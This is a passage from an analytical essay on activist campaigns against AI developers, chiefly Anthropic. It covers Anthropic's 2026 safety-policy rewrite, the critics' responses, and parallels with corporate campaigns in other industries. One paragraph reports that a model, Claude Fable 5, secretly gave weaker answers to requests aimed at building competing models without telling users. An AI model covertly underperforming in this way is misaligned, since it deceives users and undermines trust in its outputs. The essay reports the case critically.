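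The timing also counts against the idea that Anthropic's safety structures attracted the campaigns. Anthropic already had the best grade in 2024, but it drew one campaign in 2025 and six in 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause. If its structures had attracted the campaigns, they should have come earlier and should not have multiplied as its commitments weakened.

Individual activists did not seem to favour firms that had adopted safety structures as targets either. Reichstadter had chained OpenAI's doors shut before he protested at Anthropic, and Stop AI as a group also went from targeting OpenAI to targeting Anthropic. Callender planned to target OpenAI after Anthropic.

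xAI is the best evidence on the other side. It is famous, it has an office in San Francisco, and the panel failed it, yet protesters visited it once. Campaigners who simply wanted to press the worst offender within reach would have gone there more often. Meta, which is larger than any developer in the table except Google, drew no campaign at all. An activist who cares most about which company will build dangerous systems first could still have good reason to pass over both.

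The number of campaigns also doesn't measure how harsh they were. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, complained that the Ban RSI rally was far too friendly to its target. Some signs contained inside jokes, and one appealed to the company's conscience with "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". A speaker who had shouted "shut it down!" took the microphone back to explain that "it" meant recursive self-improvement, not the company. This resembles the online game run by Baron and colleagues, in which players made milder threats against a firm that already had a privacy policy. But a blockade and two hunger strikes are harsher tactics, so any such leniency depended on the group.

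### What organisers say about their choice

PauseAI gave the clearest reason for targeting a company over its commitments. *Protesters accuse Google of breaking its promises on AI safety* quotes an organiser as saying that if Google got away with breaking its word, "it sends a signal to all other labs that safety promises aren't important". The group objected to a broken promise, and a developer that had never signed the Seoul commitments could not have broken them.

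The other organisers gave reasons that had little to do with safety structures. Trazzi wanted the heads of all the leading companies to speak, because "they can't stop the race, unless other people stop". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and spoke at the November rally, said the company was among the few that might achieve recursive self-improvement by 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*. Callender's reason was leverage, as "it would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days", he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

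Callender's reasoning resembles Baron and Diermeier's advice to look for a company that a campaign can hurt. Of these explanations, only his depends on Anthropic's image, and a newly listed company would have disliked the publicity whatever its safety record.

### Is the most safety-minded developer the right target?

The argument is mostly about Anthropic because it has the best grade. Campaigners have five reasons for pressuring Anthropic, and critics who think the campaigners are punishing the wrong company can answer each one.

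Many campaigners believe that Anthropic can be influenced because some of its staff agree with them. Hu, one of the protesters, told the writer Michel Justen that "we actually like these people". In a New York Times essay that Tadepalli quotes, Jasmine Sun reports that some employees have asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if its competitors continue. In Baron and Diermeier's model, such a firm has a high p.

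But according to Sun, Amodei rejected the suggestion and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. Krueger doubted that the protests would sway employees, some of whom, he said, had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". Seven campaigns have produced no reported concession from Anthropic. Harsh tactics could also alienate the sympathetic employees who make the company look like a promising target. Tadepalli disagrees. He helped organise a strike of graduate students at the University of California in 2022, and the professors he spoke to understood that the strikers had nothing against them personally. The comparison is imperfect because the strikers were not asking professors to give up their own research, whereas Callender and Reichstadter wanted Anthropic's staff to stop theirs.

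A concession by the leader could also set a standard for everyone else. Trazzi argued that if enough company heads publicly endorsed a conditional pause, "you get global coordination around a pause". According to Sun, Amodei's answer is that Anthropic has to keep winning to keep the world safe, because its competitors won't stop if it does. This is a serious objection to the demand that Anthropic stop training models unilaterally. After Home Depot gave in, Rainforest Action Network could threaten Lowe's, but a few dozen people in San Francisco can't do much to DeepSeek. The objection has much less force against Trazzi's demand, since a promise to pause if everyone else does doesn't require a company to stop until everyone else agrees. But the promise achieves little unless the laggards make it too, and campaigners have hardly approached them.

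Companies that make safety promises give campaigners something to check. If breaking those promises carried no penalty, a safety framework would be little more than advertising, and developers that keep their word would gain nothing over those that don't. But penalties may also discourage companies from making promises. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no full framework, and none of the campaigns in the table targeted them, so a manager could conclude that it is safer to promise nothing. Campaigners could counter that incentive by also pressing companies that have no framework. PauseAI's campaign against Google did not do this, but it did limit its complaint to particular commitments, which gave Google an easy way to end the dispute.

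Coxon argues that if recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the danger, campaigners should target the company where it is likely to happen first, however well that company behaves otherwise. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Anthropic should refuse to do RSI", and reports his accusation that the company plans to start as early as 2027. Someone could accept all of this and still ask why campaigners shouldn't target OpenAI first, since Coxon accused it of the same race and it has a lower grade. Callender's only answer was to take them in turn. On Coxon's reasoning, though, a company gains nothing by having fewer safety structures, because the power of its models makes it a target.

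The last reason is that a company with a good reputation makes the race look respectable. Anthropic warns about AI more than its main rival, OpenAI. A Financial Times analysis, reported in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic also acknowledged in its stock market prospectus that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would not be safe. Campaigners find it hard to reconcile these warnings with its continued work on more powerful models, and they fear that talented people join the race because Anthropic makes it seem responsible.

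Anthropic's defenders can say that warnings about AI risk are useful whoever issues them, and that Anthropic's warnings have already hurt the company, since critics accuse it of helping to bring about a US ban on foreign access to its newest models. If activists then treat the same warnings as evidence of hypocrisy, a developer that says nothing about risk will face less criticism from both groups. Neither the defenders nor the activists have evidence on the most important question, which is whether fewer people would work on frontier AI, or more would do so at less careful companies, if Anthropic lost its good reputation.

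## Have AI developers cut back safety commitments or disclosure because these drew criticism?

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It had the best safety grade in the industry, and its staff had spent years telling outsiders how firm the promise was. Deterrence by criticism could explain the withdrawal, but so could competition, politics, or the discovery that the promise was impossible to keep. Anthropic has given the last three reasons, and the man who led the rewrite of the policy has also explained how criticism affects what he is willing to promise.

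### What Anthropic promised before and after

Anthropic's promise to pause training was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

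As of May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed thresholds and the safeguards each required. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological or chemical weapon. A model that reached it had to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which protects against misuse by customers and theft of the model by criminals. If Anthropic did not yet have ASL-3 security for such a model, it would pause training any equally capable model. More dangerous models would need ASL-4, which included protection against theft by hostile governments.

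Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares the two versions.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training until the security standard is in place | Delay the most capable models, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all close competitors have strong safeguards |
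| A competitor goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, if it admits the overall risk and presses the US government to regulate | No promise to delay, but Anthropic must explain its reasoning and get its board's approval |
| Safeguards for much more dangerous models | Required before training or release | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Regular publications | Summaries of safety assessments when a model comes out | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Roadmap of safety goals |
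| Outside review | Yearly check that the company followed its procedures | The same check, plus review of Risk Reports on the most capable models if heavily redacted |

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. That is broadly right, although the pledge had always allowed an exception and Anthropic has kept a narrower promise to delay. The larger change is in the evidence required. Anthropic previously said it would pause unless it could point to a competitor taking serious risks, but now it will go ahead unless it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that every competitor near the same level is being careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to judge this, so the promise to delay may seldom apply.

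OpenAI reserved a similar right in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The two companies have different reputations for caution but adopted much the same exception. Shared competitive pressure explains this better than the criticism each had received.

### Competition, politics and impossible promises

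Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave the competitive explanation in an interview with TIME. According to Futurism, he said that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The policy contains a fuller version of the argument, which is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

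Anthropic added, however, that this situation had not yet arisen. Under the old policy, it could have waited for a competitor to behave recklessly and then used its exception. Competition explains why the company did not want to be bound, but not the timing of its decision.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave a broader explanation with three parts. One was that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but it had no such evidence.

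Politics also played a part. Anthropic had expected governments to step in by the time its models needed the strictest safeguards, but they had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead. It also said that these safeguards would be very hard for one company to meet alone, and might be impossible without collective action. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

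Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives his own account, which he notes differs from the company's. He thinks that the poor prospects for regulation were already clear before 2026 and that the risk from current models was not high. He says the main reason for the rewrite was design flaws in the old policy.

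The flaw Karnofsky describes at most length concerns ASL-4. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing its thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect a model from state-backed thieves in that time, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the company so heavily that the effect would be the same. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste money, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement did not take effect soon.

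Karnofsky was defending a decision he had pushed for, so his judgment that the old promise was unworkable needs outside support. One of his sharpest critics, a commenter with an amateur background in computer security, provides it in the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong. The commenter recalls telling Anthropic staff for years that no company could secure its models against state hackers, and predicting that Anthropic would change the ASL-4 requirement before having to meet it. Staff told him that he lacked the expertise to judge and that the company was on track. He has no interest in excusing Anthropic, but he and Karnofsky agree that the company could not have kept this promise without a drastic change of course.

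The policy's change log fits this explanation too. Anthropic had been trimming commitments for some time:

- In October 2024 it doubled the interval between full safety assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones.
- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below.
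- In May 2025, the month in which it first applied ASL-3, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 security had to prevent.

All three changes came before Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike in September 2025, the first campaign aimed at Anthropic. Karnofsky also began pushing for the full rewrite in February 2025, seven months before the strike, so protesters cannot have caused it, though they could have affected its final form. The May 2025 change suggests that Anthropic found a requirement too demanding as the deadline for meeting it arrived.

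### What critics said about the broken promise

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeared before the 2026 policy rewrite, on the day in May 2025 when TIME revealed that Claude Opus 4 was the first model to require ASL-3. After the rewrite, critics complained more about trust than about the merits of the new policy.

The LessWrong commenter who had doubted the security pledge said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", as Odysseus was bound to stop him following the Sirens. They had also told him to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. He accepted that the text had always allowed revisions, but said that people who raised that possibility were dismissed. He compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy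 policy a week later and shares them.

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic employee whose old comments he cited, replied that he had only been rebutting a claim that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the company might later rewrite the policy was a separate question. This is a fair reading of the exchange, but a person deciding how far to trust Anthropic would have cared about both questions.

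Another commenter argued that people had relied on the pledge to pause, and had even chosen careers because of it. Karnofsky said this was probably partly true, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and said he would never have agreed to a rule that allowed changes only to the details. Others pointed to a financial motive, since Anthropic's leaders stood to become very rich when the company listed its shares. They would then have reason to drop any promise that might halt training, whether or not anyone had criticised it.

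Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments he argued against. This matters for both blame and how to read his testimony, since he can say what he thought in 2023 as an outside designer of such policies, but not what Anthropic's leaders thought when they adopted theirs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for pessimism about AI risk, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's article asked where Yudkowsky had called it empty in advance.

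Karnofsky accepts part of the criticism, writing that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself and that the company was responsible for that impression. King and McDonnell's study of boycotts describes a similar pattern, in which public claims exposed companies to attack. Anthropic suffered because its staff had made the promise sound firmer than its text was.

### Karnofsky on being held to earlier promises

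Kaplan, the company and Karnofsky did not cite criticism of the old policy as a reason for the rewrite. Karnofsky expected the change to upset people, and a company that mainly wanted to avoid criticism would have done better to keep the pledge and say nothing until it had to decide whether to honor it for a particular model.

But he does describe how criticism can discourage new promises. He had always thought of the 2023 policies as a first version, and was frustrated that people treated them as a "sacred cow" and saw any loosening as dishonourable. He writes that if he had expected this, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design at the start. He thinks people should not be afraid to make mistakes, admit them or change what isn't working, and that this fear now affects safety policies "somewhat".

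Karnofsky's statement is direct testimony that criticism makes someone in the industry want to promise less, but it does not show that any company made a weaker promise in 2023. He was describing what he would have done with hindsight, while defending an unpopular decision. The criticism also came from people who wanted Anthropic to keep its word, and most of them had no boycott or protest to threaten it with.

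The mechanism he describes also differs from the one in Baron and Diermeier's model, where an activist targets a company because it looks likely to concede. Karnofsky's concern is the penalty for changing one's mind. Suppose a promise is worth b to a company, has a chance q of turning out to be unworkable, and would cost the company c in criticism if it had to loosen it. The promise is worth making only if

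b > qc.

If loosening a promise does a company four times as much harm as making it does good, the company should make only promises with less than a one in four chance of proving unworkable. It can still promise to publish a report every six months, but it should not promise to keep out state hackers by an uncertain date. A higher c therefore discourages ambitious promises but not modest ones.

Lowering c would also lower b, however. Outsiders value a promise partly because breaking it would hurt the company, and if nobody minded when a company loosened its policy, the policy would win it little trust. Karnofsky seems to recognize this. He wants some "friction" against revisions, only less than he met, and he asks critics to judge a change on its merits without presuming that it is bad.

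His own account of what the old policy achieved also depends on embarrassment. He writes that the idea in 2023 was that a company would work hard to avoid falling short of a standard it had publicly associated with safety. He credits this with real results at Anthropic. Researchers gave priority to classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, because the policy required the model to resist people seeking help with biological weapons. Many departments with other priorities then had to cooperate to make the classifiers work. Staff considering a change to these protections would point out that the company would have to explain it in its next public report.

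The commenter who doubted the security pledge finds it odd to count the work on safeguards among the policy's successes, because he thinks a determined person could still get around those of any current model in about ten hours. A participant who had worked on such attacks corrected one of his examples, which concerned a chemical weapon that the protections did not cover. If the commenter is right, the policy may have made Anthropic work harder on its safeguards without doing much to stop a serious attacker.

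Fear of unfair criticism also seems to have limited one promise in the new policy. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report leaves out important information and covers a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. When readers asked why the company didn't require reviews immediately, Karnofsky answered that a reviewer would see highly sensitive information and have the standing to comment on it publicly. If the reviewer was unreasonable, he said, Anthropic would have "relatively little recourse", because it had chosen the reviewer and could not argue about confidential details in public.

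An Anthropic executive gives the prospect of damaging criticism as one reason for promising less scrutiny, and this is the part of his account closest to the deterrence effect. He also says that hardly anyone has experience of such reviews, and that independent reviewers are hard to find because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may donate to them. He admits that the threshold for requiring a review would ideally be lower, and blames a lack of time. The company was already arranging a review of its current Risk Report, which the policy did not require. In doing more than it had promised, it was much like the companies in Carlos and Lewis's study that earned a place on a sustainability index and did not advertise it.

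### Has Anthropic disclosed less?

Anthropic's 2026 policy requires the company to disclose more than before, which suggests that criticism has not taught it that openness is dangerous. A Risk Report must cover the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, set out the evidence on each threat, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The company must also report missed goals and changes to its Roadmap.

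Karnofsky argues dropping the pledge made this candour easier. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down while competitors continued. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he did not want to write public reports under those conditions.

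So a strict promise can discourage disclosure even without any activists, because the company suffers for an honest finding. If he is right, Anthropic's reports should now contain conclusions it would once have been reluctant to publish. If Anthropic keeps finding that every model falls just short of the thresholds, either the models are less dangerous than people feared or removing the penalty did not help much.

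The new goals are easier to check than to enforce, since Anthropic calls them public targets and not hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed one on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for getting past Anthropic's own safeguards on chemical and biological weapons that would match the combined efforts of outsiders it rewards for finding weaknesses. The company compared its method with rewards programmes for the biological safeguards that ran between April and September. It had said in February that it was only moderately confident of succeeding, so this was not an empty goal, but Anthropic grades its own progress.

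Anthropic also kept revising the new policy, despite the risk of another argument. The July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four further revisions, dated 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July.

The other useful case began in June 2026, when readers noticed a disclosure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. The model would detect requests aimed at developing competing frontier models and make its answers less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes a "huge outcry" over the secrecy. Within days Anthropic told Wired that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". According to Fortune (2026), the company still intended to downgrade some requests, citing its terms of service, which ban customers from using its models to build competing AI systems, and the risk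 that foreign adversaries would use the models to catch up with the United States.

Criticism here led to more openness, since users would now see when the safeguard applied. Willison was pleased, although he wanted Anthropic to drop such refusals entirely. But a manager at another company could conclude that disclosing less is safer. The outcry began with a passage in the system card, and without it the hidden safeguard might have gone unnoticed for a long time. Nike's admissions about child labour in its 2001 report caused it similar trouble. One test of deterrence would be whether later system cards, from Anthropic and its competitors, describe unpopular safeguards as frankly.

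The people who complained about Fable 5 were also not demanding more safety. They included researchers and developers who found the restriction unfair, and the restriction had a partly commercial purpose. Karnofsky warns of this kind of backlash, writing that rules which impose heavy burdens for small safety gains will make people dislike safety measures in general. Some critics may therefore accuse a developer of breaking its safety promises while others say its safety measures go too far. Dropping a measure, as companies did with their diversity programmes, can satisfy the second group but gives the first a new complaint.

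### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The announcement came nine months after Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, a week into Elliot Callender's hunger strike, and eleven days after the protests at the company's stock market debut.

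The timing suggests that campaigners may have had some influence, but other evidence counts against it. Amodei had called for slower development in September, and Anthropic was already planning further work on the subject before the November protests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a Roadmap, published on 19 October, in which the company said that rules against releasing dangerous models might need to be supplemented by measures on the speed of research. The pause applied to releases, whereas most of the protesters wanted Anthropic to stop training or to give up recursive self-improvement. Callender was still fasting two days later.

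Whatever caused the pause, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that criticism had pushed Anthropic into doing less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The essay proposes principles for legislation and describes steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the principles, which include audits, a speed limit on self-improvement, and outside evaluators who work inside the company with employee-like access. A company that regretted being open to scrutiny would be unlikely to ask for such evaluators.

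The pause also supports one of Karnofsky's arguments. He wrote in February that pausing unilaterally would make Anthropic look "deluded" in the political climate of the time, but could be right in other circumstances that nobody could define in advance. A company can evidently hold back without having promised to. But the old policy gave outsiders more to hold Anthropic to, because it stated when training would stop and what had to be in place before it resumed. If Anthropic starts releasing models again before its critics think it is ready, they will find it harder to show that it has broken its word.

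## How have campaigns in other industries rewarded adopters and pressed laggards?

For decades, activists in forestry, banking, farming and electronics have had to decide how to treat a company that has made a promise, as Anthropic's critics did in 2026. A company left alone may let its promise lapse, but if activists keep pressing it, its competitors may conclude that promises bring trouble. Activists have tried moving on to the next company, agreeing to stop, publishing rankings, awarding praise and seals, and letting some groups threaten while others cooperate. All of these methods run into the hold-up problem, because one group's promise doesn't bind the others.

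### Moving on to the next company

In its logging campaign, Rainforest Action Network pressed Home Depot, then Lowe's, then Boise Cascade, and used each concession to help win the next. It then turned to another timber company, Weyerhaeuser, again starting with a customer. That customer, the grocery chain Trader Joe's, eventually agreed to stop buying Weyerhaeuser's paper products.

This order can protect a company that concedes early. According to Baron and Diermeier, the first company in an industry to concede is at a disadvantage only briefly if activists go on to press its competitors. Rainforest Action Network also asks each new target to do more than the last, and a success can bring in donations that pay for a harsher campaign against the next company. The first company therefore gets the mildest terms, which gives companies a reason to concede early unless they expect activists never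 to reach them.

In its campaign on bank lending, the group wrote to Citigroup in April 2000, calling it the "World's Most Destructive Bank" and asking it to stop financing fossil fuel extraction and the destruction of forests. Citigroup was then the world's largest bank for project finance. Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network defends forests, climate against Citigroup, 2000-2004* describes two years of meetings in which bank officials talked willingly but settled nothing. Meanwhile, students cut up their Citigroup credit cards and boycotted its recruitment events, and in April 2001 protesters in 12 countries joined a day of action. Ilyse Hogue, who managed the campaign, thought it began to make progress in the summer of 2002, after Enron and other scandals had weakened the bank, according to Baron and Yurday (2004), in *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign Rainforest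 Action Network and Citigroup (C)*.

Citigroup and Rainforest Action Network announced a ceasefire in April 2003 (*Citigroup's statement re Rainforest Action Network & the environment*, 2003). In January 2004 Citigroup agreed not to finance projects in critical natural habitats unless the borrower could show that they would do no significant damage, and not to finance commercial logging in rainforests. Two months later Rainforest Action Network wrote to ten other financial institutions, including eight of the nine largest US banks. It gave them about six weeks, until Earth Day, to adopt standards that met or exceeded Citigroup's (Stempel, *Biggest US banks targeted by environmental group*, 2004).

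Citigroup held out for almost four years. When it conceded, the group had a written policy to show the other banks and an ally that would benefit if they followed. Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to lobby Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and the group accepted. Other companies have gone further and joined activists' campaigns. strategy+business describes research by Mary-Hunter McDonnell on such cases, including Nordstrom and H&M, which joined a boycott over Australian wool in 2004, and Nike and Harley-Davidson, which joined one over leather from deforested parts of the Amazon in 2009.

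Several of the banks did give way, but the scandals had also weakened some of them, so the sequence was not the only cause. Citigroup had about three years of relative peace. In February 2007 Rainforest Action Network (2007) acknowledged that the bank had become a world leader in 2004, but complained that it had "dragged its feet long enough" on climate change. Common Dreams (2007) reported that in October the group opened a new campaign against Citigroup and Bank of America over coal, promising "a ruckus in the streets". Both banks had already changed their policies under pressure from the same group.

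The group said it chose the two banks because they led the financing of coal mines, which the 2004 agreement had not settled, though a manager could take the choice as proof that conceding gains a company nothing. When Citigroup later cut its lending to coal mining, Rainforest Action Network's *Citigroup Announces Financing Cuts for Global Coal Industry* called this encouraging but only a partial step, and the group concentrated on Morgan Stanley, which it named as a laggard. The group therefore returned to adopters with new demands, and moved on again when they met part of them.

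Other groups remained free to target Citigroup. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Open letter scientists urge Citi stop financing fossil fuel expansion* (2024) was part of a summer of protests led by five organisations. Citigroup, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had already left the Equator Principles, the project finance standards that Citigroup had helped to write, in March 2024, according to Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024), in *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*. All four said that the principles would continue to inform their lending. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* notes that the departures followed changes to the rules for signatories, so the protests are not needed to explain them.

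Campaigning against one company after another is most effective if companies that activists have not yet approached change on their own. Briscoe, Gupta and Anner (2016), in *For activists, disruption gains attention, but education changes minds*, studied whether this happened in a 2009 campaign against the clothing company Russell Athletic. Russell had closed a factory in Honduras after its 1,300 workers tried to unionise. An American student group pressed universities, Russell's biggest institutional customers, to drop the company.

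The students began with protests and sit-ins, which persuaded a few of the universities they targeted. Other universities did not follow, and their administrators told the researchers that nobody should cave in to intimidation. The students then brought workers from the closed factory to speak on campuses, and universities began to drop Russell whether or not anyone had protested there. More than 75 pledged to cut ties unless Russell reopened the factory, and the company gave in.

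The order of events weakens the comparison. The protests came first, so by the time the workers toured, more people knew about the factory and some universities had already left. Briscoe and colleagues think that early disruption can make later tactics more effective. Universities also differ from companies, which may fear losing customers to a competitor that gives way first. Still, the result fits the bank campaign reasonably well, since the group could both threaten the other banks and offer them a policy that a large competitor had judged workable.

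### Agreeing to stop

A group can also offer to end its campaign once a company publicly commits to making a change by a certain date, and check later whether the company followed through. Campaigners against cages for laying hens have done this on a large scale. Their main coalition, the Open Wing Alliance, has 84 member organisations in about 72 countries.

By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the cage-free egg commitments due by 2024, up from 89 percent a year earlier, according to Sarfas in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reports that the figure covers 1,147 companies and that 45.7 percent of laying hens in the United States now live outside cages.

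The rate covers only promises whose deadlines have passed. The Open Wing Alliance (2023) counted almost 2,500 commitments, of which companies had completed 1,157, or about 46 percent. Most of the rest were not yet due. Companies that find a promise difficult are more likely to set a late deadline, so promises with later deadlines may be kept less often.

Counting companies can also overstate a campaign's success. A reader of Betts (2025), *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*, asked why the alliance didn't weight companies by the number of eggs they use. If the 8 percent that missed their deadlines bought half the eggs, the kept promises would reach only half the hens that the campaign was meant to help. The alliance also does its own counting, and it has an interest in showing that its campaigns work. California and several other American states have banned the sale of eggs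 from caged hens, so some of these companies would have had to change part of their supply anyway.

Even with these doubts, the method deals better than most with a company's fear that campaigners will come back. The demand is narrow, and both sides can tell when the company has met it. The coalition's members campaign for the same thing, so one promise can satisfy dozens of groups. If five groups each have a 10 percent chance of attacking a company in a given year, the chance that at least one attacks is 41 percent. A truce with one group lowers this only to 34 percent, whereas a truce with all five removes the risk.

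McDonald's worked with People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) on its animal welfare policies for nine years, but this truce did not protect it from other activists. In 2004, the Animal Rights Militia attacked two of its restaurants in California and caused considerable damage. According to Baron and colleagues, PETA ended the truce in 2009 in a disagreement over how to slaughter chickens and launched a campaign called "McCruelty". PETA thought McDonald's had fallen behind Burger King and Wendy's. A truce can therefore end because competitors improve, even if the company's own conduct has not worsened.

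The follow-up also gives companies a reason not to make promises. In October 2025 the Open Wing Alliance (2025) published a ranking that divided companies into "Early Birds", which were keeping their promises, and "Bad Eggs", which were stalling or concealing what they had done. It covered only companies with worldwide cage-free commitments, so a food company that had promised nothing could not be a Bad Egg. The alliance's 82 percent figure for companies making good progress, which Foodservice Footprint's *Food businesses crack cage-free challenge* (2025) reports, also leaves out companies without such commitments.

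### Scorecards

A scorecard can avoid this problem if it covers every large company in an industry, including those that never promised anything. Greenpeace's guide to electronics companies did so, scoring the leading makers of computers, phones, televisions and game consoles out of ten on toxic chemicals, electronic waste and, from the eighth edition, energy. It awarded points for commitments as well as for finished products, and deducted points from companies that lied, behaved differently in different countries or broke their word.

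Hewlett-Packard (HP) went through almost every stage of this system. Its main commitment was to stop using vinyl plastic (PVC) and brominated flame retardants, which Greenpeace wanted removed from electronics.

| When | What HP did | Its place in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2009 | Set a 2009 deadline for removing both materials from its computers | Up from 13th to 10th, with 6.7 points |
| Early 2009 | Admitted that it would miss the deadline and lost a penalty point | 16th, last but one |
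| July 2009 | Gave a new deadline of 2011, with no products yet free of the materials | 14th |
| November 2011 | Cut greenhouse gas emissions and avoided paper from companies linked to illegal logging | 1st, with 5.9 points |

HP rose in Greenpeace's ranking when it made its promise, then fell further than it had risen when it broke that promise. Greenpeace's *Guide to Greener Electronics* (2009) records the penalty point and says that HP admitted the problem in a telephone call that February. Dell and Lenovo each lost a point for the same reason. Greenpeace named Apple and Acer as the only two of the five largest computer makers still keeping their commitments. Apple's computers were almost entirely free of both materials, apart from certified power cords.

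Greenpeace held protests alongside the ranking. Chemistry World's *Greenpeace launches worldwide protest as HP backpedals on commitment to eliminate PVC* quotes a campaigner who claimed that HP was doing less than any of its competitors. HP replied that its new business computers would be free of the materials by autumn 2010, and all its new computers by the end of 2011. Dell and Lenovo had broken the same promise but had not faced a similar worldwide protest, at least at that point.

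The Los Angeles Times' *Hewlett-Packard tops Greenpeace Guide to Greener Electronics* (2011) attributes HP's later first place largely to lower emissions and better paper buying, so the ranking does not show that HP solved the original problem. HP also won with a lower score than the one that had put it tenth a few years before, presumably because Greenpeace had made the criteria harder. This kept the leaders working, but a company that kept the same promises could not count on keeping a good score.

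A penalty for breaking promises favours modest ones, as with Anthropic's pledge to pause. Greenpeace limited this effect by giving points for making a promise and by scoring companies that made none as well. It also penalised conduct other than missed deadlines. It deducted a point from Nokia and Motorola after testing whether they took back old phones in the Philippines, Thailand, Russia, Argentina and India. In 2010 it gave Toshiba a second penalty point for misleading customers, according to Perry (2010), in *Electronics Companies Receive Darts and Laurels from Greenpeace*.

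In 2008 Greenpeace began grading large American supermarket chains on the seafood they sold, and in 2009 it launched a campaign called "Traitor Joe's" against Trader Joe's, which had scored near the bottom. In March 2010 the chain promised to sell only sustainable seafood by the end of 2012. Other chains had also scored badly, so the ranking only narrowed the choice of target. Greenpeace probably chose Trader Joe's because it was a well-liked brand whose customers might object to its seafood, much as Rainforest Action Network targeted Ford rather than General Motors because of its brand.

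*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examined whether companies improve after receiving poor ratings. It studied how several hundred firms responded to environmental ratings that an independent agency published for investors. Poorly rated firms might have planned to improve anyway, so the study used a moment when the agency expanded its coverage. The firms that the agency then rated for the first time had not prompted the rating by changing their conduct.

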